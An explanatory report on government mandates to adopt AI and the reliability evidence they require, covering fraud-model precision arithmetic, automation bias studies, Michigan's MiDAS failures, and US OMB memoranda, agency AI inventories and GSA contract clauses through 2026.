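# Government mandates to adopt AI and how they handle evidence of unreliability

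## What an AI adoption mandate is and how reliability is measured

An AI adoption mandate is a government plan, order, target or purchasing rule that pushes public bodies to use artificial intelligence (AI). These bodies include courts, benefits offices, tax authorities and public health insurers, whose mistakes can leave a person without an income, a home or medical treatment. The government therefore needs to know how often each system is wrong, and for whom. Reliability evidence consists of the test results, monitoring data, audits and appeal outcomes that help to show this. Assurance is the work of producing and checking this evidence before a system goes live and while it runs.

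Governments have so far adopted AI faster than they have checked it. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 36 member countries for its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). The survey covers 2023 and 2024 and does not include the United States or Germany. Of the 36 countries, 35 used AI in at least one area of government, but only 14 required a risk assessment before deployment and 11 audited systems afterwards. Half said that evidence of potential savings or efficiency informed their decisions to adopt AI, but only 10 had studied the impact of any use case, meaning one application of AI to one task in an agency. The OECD asks whether expectations and pressure guide adoption more than demonstrated value does. The survey cannot answer this, because a country without a general requirement may still have agencies that test carefully.

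### Forms of mandate

The simplest kind of AI adoption mandate is an order to government agencies, such as memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025. An order can also impose safety duties, and what agencies do then depends heavily on whether adoption or safety has an enforced deadline.

With numerical targets, ministers can report on adoption. A target might be set for the number of use cases, the share of staff who have a chatbot, or the share of claims that a computer settles alone. Czechia's Committee for AI, for example, publishes action plans with performance indicators, and one of the goals is wider use of AI in the public sector. Some governments also publish an inventory of each agency's use cases, and a new use case raises the count whether or not it works well.

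A budget can also act as a mandate. Suppose a finance ministry assumes that AI will save an agency 5% of its costs and cuts the agency's budget by that amount in advance. The agency then has to find the saving somewhere, so nobody needs to order it to use AI. It also has a reason to keep a faulty system running, because switching the system off would reopen the gap in its budget.

Purchasing deals put milder pressure on agencies to adopt AI. A central office negotiates one price and one contract for a product, and any agency can then start using it with little effort. The contract also determines what the buyer can find out about the product. The OECD warns that AI contracts may fail to cover monitoring and auditability. It also found that 15 of its 36 countries gave agencies no central support for buying AI.

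### Three kinds of system

Governments and journalists use the word AI for systems that fail in different ways. Fixed-rule automation applies rules that people wrote, such as one that stops a benefit when reported wages pass a limit. Many engineers would not call this AI. Its errors come from bad data or from the rule itself, and a bad rule gives the same wrong answer in every case of the same type. Checking such a system means comparing its rules with the law and running them on past cases.

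Statistical models that score people learn from past cases which features went together with an outcome such as fraud, then score each new claim. Officials choose the threshold above which the system flags a claim. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, so some error is unavoidable. Testers can estimate how much error to expect if the past cases resemble the new ones.

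Language models draft letters, summarise files and answer questions. These tasks often have no single correct output, so an evaluator has to write test questions, decide which answers are right and grade the results. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) put 89 questions about food benefits to a chatbot built for caseworkers. It got 85% right in multiple-choice form and 76% when it had to answer in its own words. These scores describe one product from about 2025 and are no guide to the models of late 2026, but the gap suggests that any single accuracy figure may depend on the question format. Some use of language models will also be missing from agency inventories. The OECD notes that agencies usually buy or build scoring tools through a formal process, whereas public servants can open a general-purpose chatbot on a personal account without anyone's approval.

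### False positives, base rates and precision

Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate. A scoring model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The flagged honest claims are false positives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
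| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The model's precision is the share of its flags that are right: 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%. Most people expect a much higher number from a model that catches 90% of fraud and errs on only 5% of honest claims. The trouble is that the 5% applies to a group 99 times as large. For a base rate *b*, a catch rate *c* and a false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

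precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same model would have a precision of 67% if 10% of claims were fraudulent, but below 2% if only 0.1% were. High precision in a pilot on claims that already looked suspicious therefore does not carry over to the whole caseload.

A vendor could truthfully describe this model as 95% accurate, because it sorts 949,500 of the million claims correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. Averages can also mislead about fairness. The overall false positive rate would still be 5% if it were 3% for nine-tenths of honest claimants and 23% for the remaining tenth, who might be people with irregular hours or several employers.

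The model still helps officials find fraud. Of the 58,500 claims it flags, 9,000 are fraudulent, whereas an official who checked the same number at random would expect to find 585. If a flag only leads the official to ask for a payslip, the inconvenience to an honest claimant is small, but if it automatically stops payments, 49,500 honest claims go unpaid.

### What appeals leave out

An agency that never audits its flags may still know how many people appealed and won. If 5% of the people wrongly flagged in the example appeal, and all of them win, the agency sees 2,475 decisions reversed but has no record of the other 47,025 errors. The reversals amount to about 4% of the 58,500 flags, although about 85% of the flags are wrong.

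The success rate among those who appeal, 100% in this example, is no better as a measure, though it overstates the error rate instead of understating it. People appeal if they understand the letter, have the time and expect to win, so they are not a random sample of those flagged. Nobody appeals against the 1,000 frauds that the model missed. To learn the real error rate, an agency has to have trained staff decide a random sample of cases again, including both flagged and unflagged ones.

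Michigan eventually did something close to this, years late. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties, often with no official involved. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it falsely accused about 40,000 people. That number is rough, because the state's review covered 49,910 people, some with several cases, and counted reversals by case. According to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about one in fourteen. Nobody had appealed the other 62,784, and staff who later reviewed them reversed some 44,000. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much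 money but had not intended fraud. The better-known error rate of 93%, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier look at only part of the cases. MiDAS was an old system that relied on simple rules, so these figures are evidence about the agency, not about what AI can do in late 2026.

### The rule of three

Testing before launch avoids the bias in appeals, but small tests reveal little about rare errors. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in 300 test cases. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore conclude, at the conventional 95% confidence level, only that the error rate is below 1%.

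After *n* tests without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of a complication rate of zero. An agency with a million claims and an error rate just under 1% would still make nearly 10,000 wrong decisions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free tests. If a group of claimants supplies only 30 of the 300 test cases, the limit for that group is about 10%.

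The arithmetic also assumes that the test cases are a random draw from the cases the system will meet in use. Michigan's experience suggests why this matters. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. (Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual income in a similar way.) Averaging does no harm to a claimant who earned the same amount every week, but if someone worked in January, lost the job and claimed in February, the average shows wages in weeks when there were none. A test on 300 cases with steady earnings would have shown no errors.

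### Human review and automation bias

Governments often respond to concerns about false positives by promising human review, in which an official checks the output before or after it takes effect. This review depends on the official noticing the errors, which automation bias can prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it.

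The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues comes closest to the work of a benefits office. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits, and gave each of them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had fixed the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%. On average, the suggestions raised accuracy from 49% to 70%. On the questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without help scored 38%, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. The loss was worst on easy questions, where wrong suggestions eliminated about two-thirds of the correct answers. Caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual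 accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also ignored many correct suggestions, reaching only 76% accuracy with chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time. Because the researchers scripted the suggestions, the result concerns human judgement and does not go out of date as models improve.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a second experiment, this one on the review step itself. In it, 292 people did an online prediction task with a recommendation from an algorithm or another participant. Only some could adjust the recommendation. Being able to adjust it made people more willing to use the algorithm, but they were less likely to step in when its recommendation was among the least accurate, and the final decisions were worse.

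Other experiments find no such bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did relied on paid online workers with no stake in the answer. That difference is a fair objection to results from an online prediction task. It applies less to the Los Angeles result, because those participants advise benefit applicants for a living. However, they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and 37% of them failed an attention check.

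Officials may also see an error and let it stand. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) studied Polish job centres where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, partly because of policy and the way their offices worked. Rates of agreement alone therefore cannot show whether officials accepted a result because they judged it sound or despite seeing an error. In *Governing with AI*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues express concern that Spanish police followed a risk score for gender-based violence in 95% of cases, but the figure is alarming only if the score was wrong much more than 5% of the time.

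In Michigan, the agency later reversed 85% of the unappealed findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator. The rate may be lower because review helped or because investigators received different cases. Either way, 44% is a very high error rate after human review. In the worked example, reviewers who caught half of the false positives and kept every true one would still leave 24,750 honest claims flagged, and precision would rise only to 27%. An agency can test its own reviewers by giving them cases with known errors, without telling them which ones, and counting how many they catch.

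### Three questions for each case

Governments with very different AI systems can be compared by asking what evidence of reliability they required before and after deployment, how failures came to light, and how officials corrected those failures or withdrew the system.

The evidence a requirement produces depends on whether it calls for measurements or only for paperwork. An impact assessment, for example, is a document written before deployment that states a system's purpose, data, expected benefit and possible harms, and an agency can complete one without testing anything.

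An agency can discover failures through its own monitoring, or outsiders can expose them, as largely happened in Michigan. Lawyers for the accused discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations, Carr writes. The state auditor found that appeals had upheld only 8% of fraud findings and that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

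Correction happens in stages that can be years apart. Michigan's agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later it finished its review and began to refund $20.8 million, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported. In January 2024, after a legal battle that Bridge Michigan says lasted nearly nine years, a judge approved a further $20 million for more than 3,000 of the accused. By then some of them had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

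## The US federal order to adopt AI and its April 2026 safety deadline

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the president, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as memorandum M-25-21. Its main purpose was to make agencies adopt AI faster, but it also gave them one year to put safeguards around their most consequential AI or stop using it.

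### What OMB ordered

OMB told agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to treat AI governance as a way to enable innovation. Every agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer, and the larger ones had 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers contracts with vendors.

OMB set no target for the number of use cases, but it can easily track adoption because nearly every agency must publish an annual inventory of its use cases. In an April 2026 speech, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the technology news site FedScoop. The inventory does not show how often the chatbots are wrong.

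The safety duties apply only to high-impact AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, their health and safety, their access to government services, or certain public assets such as critical infrastructure. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the detection of fraud against government services, decisions about benefits and the hiring of federal staff. The order excludes national security systems and any software that only follows rules written by people, so a federal system built like MiDAS would need none of the safeguards.

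### The seven minimum practices

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven practices for their high-impact AI and had to stop using any tool that did not comply.

1. Agencies must test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world, and plan how to reduce the risks. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code or model may query the tool and study its answers, or hand test data to the vendor and receive the results.
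2. They must write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An independent reviewer comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. They must monitor the tool in use, with tests and periodic human review "where feasible", to catch falling performance and changes in the data or the setting.
4. They must train the staff who act on the tool's output, and check that the training worked.
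5. They must provide human oversight that suits the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm if something goes wrong.
6. They must give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An existing appeals process will do.
7. They must let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

OMB does not say how accurate a tool has to be. Agencies need a plan for switching off high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is. It also decides how many cases to test, and it does not have to publish the results. The fraud model in the earlier example, whose flags were right only about 15% of the time, could satisfy all seven practices. OMB had some reason not to set a number, since no single figure would suit both a translation tool and a program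 that helps read breast exams. But it could have required each agency to set a figure for each tool in advance and publish how the tool performed against it.

The independent reviewer works for the same agency. OMB asks only that this person took no part in developing the tool. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, but OMB gives the reviewer no power to stop the deployment.

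Nor does OMB require agencies to decide a random sample of cases again, so errors that nobody appeals against may stay hidden.

### Exemptions

An agency can avoid all seven practices by finding that a tool's output is not a principal basis for a decision. OMB's wording seems to limit this, since "a" principal basis implies that a decision can have several, and a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But OMB also noted that a tool can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it, and agencies have relied heavily on that distinction.

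According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies in August 2026 that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, although hiring is on OMB's list of high-impact uses. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the decision has its own justification. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said the aim was to help agencies that had been "overly cautious".

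An official who evaluates the candidate afresh may well catch the tool's mistakes, but the Los Angeles experiment with caseworkers suggests that many officials will not evaluate afresh. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that AI summaries and recommendations about a candidate would logically have a large influence on the outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be harder to evade, though it would also cover many tools that do little harm.

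OMB presumes that AI uses on its list of 15 are high-impact. An official who believes this is wrong for a particular use must put the finding in writing and notify the Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies recorded 110 such findings in their 2025 inventories, FedScoop reported. They labelled 445 uses high-impact, or 12.3% of the total, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

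The share varies widely between agencies. It was 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the category. HHS found another 13 to be exempt. One is a tool from the data company Palantir that extracts information about the parents of children separated from them at the border. HHS had classed the tool as safety-impacting a year earlier, but now argued that it only pulls data points out of notices, so its output is not a principal basis for any decision. Anex-Ries replied that the margin for error with such children is extremely low and complained that HHS's justifications were only two sentences long. FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made the same argument for ELITE, another Palantir tool, because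 its output consists of address data.

Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. OMB doesn't set a maximum number of people or months. People should be able to opt out "when possible", and agencies should apply the seven practices where practicable.

Finally, the Chief AI Officer can waive one or more practices after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Agencies have hardly used this power, which is unsurprising because a finding that a tool is not high-impact removes all seven practices at once and does not need renewing. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes only one waiver,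 which excuses a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Department of Energy had already classed that tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

OMB wants Chief AI Officers to "champion their agency's AI goals" while also certifying pilots, granting waivers and overseeing compliance. Combining these roles has advantages, because a senior official who knows the agency's tools is well placed to get them tested and can overrule a colleague's finding that a tool is not high-impact. But the same official has to show progress on adoption, and withdrawing a tool looks like a setback. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) adds that some officers hold the post in an acting capacity or alongside unrelated duties, with little support.

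### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

Much of this framework predates the Trump administration's order. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, which OMB issued in March 2024 under the Biden administration. That memorandum already used the "principal basis" test, kept independent review inside the agency, and made the Chief AI Officer responsible for both promoting AI and granting waivers. Langevin describes the 2025 waiver standard as more permissive, but both documents state the grounds for granting a waiver in the same words.

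| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year from OMB | 3 April 2026 |
| Who can exempt a listed use | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited and certified |
| Accuracy for different groups | Agencies must test for significant disparities | No specific test |
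| Repeat testing | At least once a year | Agencies set the schedule |
| People who receive an adverse decision | Agencies must tell them about the AI | No duty to tell them |
| Opting out | A required option for AI that affects rights | Only in pilots, when possible |

The loss of the test for disparities matters most for evidence of reliability. An agency could document every practice in M-25-21 without discovering that its fraud model wrongly flags people with irregular hours far more often than others. M-24-10 might not have caught this either, because its test concerned demographic groups, but it did require agencies to break down their accuracy figures.

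Stricter rules do not guarantee better compliance, though. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that agencies were supposed to take under earlier federal AI policies.

### The inventory as a record

Anyone outside government who wants to check compliance has to rely mainly on the inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to describe the problem and the expected benefits for every use case. If a use is both high-impact and fully deployed, the agency also fills in nine fields about risk, seven of them multiple choice. In one field the agency reports whether it tested the tool before deployment, but none of the nine covers how many cases it tested, how often the tool was wrong or for whom.

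The entries can also be inaccurate. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that DHS take steps to verify its submissions, and lists the recommendation as open. Later, in its January 2026 inventory, DHS described a translation tool used in immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but in a July update it gave June 2025 as the date the tool went into use.

The number of reported use cases is a poor measure of AI adoption. Agencies reported about 3,600 for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started including research projects, and she did not attribute the increase to much greater use of AI.

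Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in agencies' inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had prepared these inventories before the April deadline, and OMB had told them to update their entries by then, so the updates are better evidence of what the deadline achieved than the 85% figure.

### What happened in April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the Department of Veterans Affairs gave the most substantial answer. It had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopy results and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied. The department had reported 215 high-impact uses in its 2025 inventory, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal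 government*, so it filled in the nine fields for fewer than half of them. Friedler noticed that the 2025 inventory gave less detail than the previous one about how the department protects veterans.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. It did not name those uses, and its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA also said it had removed non-compliant uses. A spokesperson said its one remaining high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, but according to the inventory, the tool had no completed independent review and its monitoring was still in development. The State Department retired one high-impact tool and kept two, but gave no information about appeals for either.

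Other agencies decided that some systems they had classed as high-impact were not. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use still failed to meet all the requirements. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, reported that it had not needed to end any use, but outsiders cannot check this because its inventory does not sort uses by risk.

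HHS, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Transportation published no update and did not respond. HHS, though, may have had nothing to document, because it had labeled only two tools high-impact and its inventory listed both as still in pre-deployment.

The Justice Department classed 114 of its 315 AI uses as high-impact, including nine at the FBI, FedScoop reported. When the department published its inventory of those uses, the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of the nine, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

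A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries thought they had effectively had two years' notice, since M-24-10 had set out much the same safeguards.

### Late updates and enforcement

DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. The update listed over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and filled in most of the missing information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Other changes removed information. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard details it had published earlier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence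 plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".

ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. The other was a résumé screener introduced only in January. In one case DHS increased protection by classing a new airport screening tool, "Answer Engine", as high-impact, but it marked the tool's appeal process as not applicable.

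Under M-25-21, DHS should have switched off any deployed high-impact tool that did not comply by 3 April. Anex-Ries asked what had happened with these tools between April and July, and the department had not responded when FedScoop published. FedScoop did not report any action by OMB over the delay. OMB can demand reports from agencies and hold periodic reviews, but M-25-21 contains no penalty for an agency that keeps a non-compliant tool running. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person wrongly flagged by such a tool would probably need another legal basis for a complaint.

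Outsiders and internal watchdogs have done most of the visible checking since then. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses to OMB. In September 2026 its inspector general said it needed better classifications for such uses and an AI governance board, which M-25-21 had given major agencies 90 days to set up (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). A report that same month found that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI (Cohn, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026). In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. It is less clear whether the Justice Department has documented its high-impact tools since April.

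### Did the deadline work?

Supporters of the deadline can point to the tools that agencies withdrew. Veterans Affairs withdrew four, Labor and NASA say they removed others, and ICE dropped a risk score it had used for seven years. The deadline also made agencies write down safeguards for tools that had been running without any public account of them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had kept about 85% of the earlier risk designations, 175 in all, so they did not abandon the high-impact label wholesale.

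However, there is little evidence that any of the tools were withdrawn because they were unreliable. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the Hurricane Score probably had not helped ICE as intended, but she called this a guess. The tool that the State Department retired had been a pilot, so it may have been exempt anyway. An agency might withdraw a tool because tests showed too many errors, nobody had finished the paperwork, or the contract had ended, and the inventory has no field for the reason. The number of withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards caught bad tools.

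Critics argue that agencies escaped the deadline by reclassifying their tools. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their risk designation between 2024 and 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of the cases, the agency relied on the "principal basis" test. Some reclassifications are easy to defend, such as that of Copilot, a general office assistant that the Energy Department had probably been too cautious in calling high-impact. The change to the traveller identity tool is harder to defend, because OMB's own list includes some uses of biometric identification and Customs and Border Protection offered no explanation.

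The critics' reading fits HHS and parts of DHS well, but not Veterans Affairs, which kept the label on dozens of medical tools and completed the paperwork. The difference seems to depend largely on how each agency interpreted two words in OMB's definition. HHS had settled on its interpretation by the time it published its inventory, months before the deadline, so a stricter deadline would not have changed the result.

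## What US purchasing rules ask AI vendors to prove

An agency that buys AI usually cannot inspect the model, and the vendor may change it after the sale. The agency therefore depends on its contract for evidence of reliability. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum M-25-22, sets the rules for these contracts.

### Required and recommended under M-25-22

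M-25-22 covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and older contracts renewed after that date. It does not cover national security systems or common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

Before inviting bids, an agency must identify the tool's foreseeable uses and judge, as far as practicable, whether any is high-impact. If so, it must tell vendors what documentation they will have to supply. A footnote in the purchasing rules describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 uses the broader phrase "a principal basis". The footnote defers to M-25-21, so the broader wording should prevail, but a buyer who reads only the purchasing rules could easily exempt too many uses.

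Agencies must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable" when they compare bids. As in M-25-21, the agency decides how many test cases to use, and OMB does not require vendors to submit an error rate for the task in question.

OMB sets firmer requirements for the contract itself. The agency must be able to evaluate the tool regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must allow the access and time for this. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data. The data should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor, which could otherwise tune its product to pass. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then monitor the work closely and obtain results that others could reproduce, if practicable.

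| Stage | What agencies must do | What OMB only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Before award | Test the products on offer, as far as practicable | Hold demonstrations in conditions close to real use |
| In use | Monitor performance and secure the right to run their own tests | Review periodically whether the tool is worth its cost and risk |
| Poor results | No specific remedy | Make vendors correct unacceptable behaviour, and tie payment to performance |
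| New model version | No specific duty | Require advance notice, a performance standard before release, and a return to the old version if the new one fails |
| Exit | Include terms that make it affordable to switch vendors | Decide in advance what would justify ending use |

The fourth row matters most for language models, because companies replace them often and the model an agency tested may be gone within a year. An agency that leaves out the recommended terms has to rely on its own monitoring to notice that a new version performs worse. The public may not find out, because OMB requires contracts to let agencies share test results internally but does not require them to let agencies publish the results.

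### One-dollar chatbots and USAi

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for 47 cents, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents.

All four deals came before 30 September, so the testing rules in M-25-22 did not yet apply. OMB had rescinded the Biden administration's purchasing memorandum in April, so for about six months, apparently neither set of rules covered new bids. Agencies still had to follow M-25-21 if they used a chatbot for high-impact work. For everything else, each agency decided what evidence it needed.

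In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a shared platform where agencies can collect evidence by trying models from several companies before they buy. This helps agencies with few engineers, but they still have to supply realistic cases and know the right answers to them, since a model that summarizes public reports well may misread a payslip.

The low prices both help and hinder testing. Agencies can try several products with almost no money at risk, and competition between vendors makes it easier to drop a bad one. But the staff time for a proper test costs far more than the chatbot, so a manager may find it hard to justify. Staff may also depend on the product by the time the discount ends. OMB's M-25-22 responds to this danger by suggesting that agencies could favour vendors that do not use exclusive discounts to concentrate spending.

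In early 2026, the government also dropped a vendor for reasons unrelated to error rates. It ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military and surveillance uses, a break that Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls "very public".

### The "unbiased AI principles"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke AI". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Any language model an agency buys must meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant answers in favour of a dogma, and its developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgments.

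Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model (often called a model card or system card), instructions for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Only the summary document is likely to contain test scores, which OMB says are often included but does not require. An agency that wants more may ask for the results of bias tests, or for scores on accuracy and honesty when questions are ambiguous.

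Truth-seeking bears on accuracy, but the required documents describe a model in general, so a benefits office would learn little from them about how often the model misapplies an income rule. The disclosures can still help with a purchase, because OMB lets agencies use them more broadly in comparing bids if they announce this in advance. Vendors that resell another company's model may have less to disclose because they depend on the developer's cooperation.

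Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. A developer's own tests are useful because they can be far more extensive than any an agency could run, but the developer chooses which results to publish. Hickok's point about existing contracts applies to the one-dollar deals. Agencies have to add the new terms to older contracts only as far as practicable, but they should add them before extending a contract.

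M-26-04 has a stronger sanction than M-25-22. OMB tells agencies to make compliance with the principles a condition of payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It gives no such instruction for a tool that makes too many mistakes. An agency could argue that persistent factual errors violate the truth-seeking principle, but that argument would be a poor fit for a complaint about miscalculated benefits. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

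### What became of GSA's contract clause

GSA tried to turn these policies into standard contract language. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Industry pushed back, and GSA issued a heavily revised version in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that, after more than 75 further comments, GSA adopted a final text in late September as a "class deviation", which applies until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

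The GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover a statistical fraud score that uses no language model. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

Most of the wording about unbiased AI has been removed. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the old requirement unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means.

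The final clause goes further than M-25-22 on model changes. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, describes its terms. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access. The agency can also run automated tests on the system as its own staff use it, which gives better evidence than a vendor's demonstration of a separate copy.

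The contractor has seven days to report a change that makes the model perform worse or answer less truthfully. Zava points out that this period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it only after the new version has handled many cases. A contractor that does not look for the problem may never report it.

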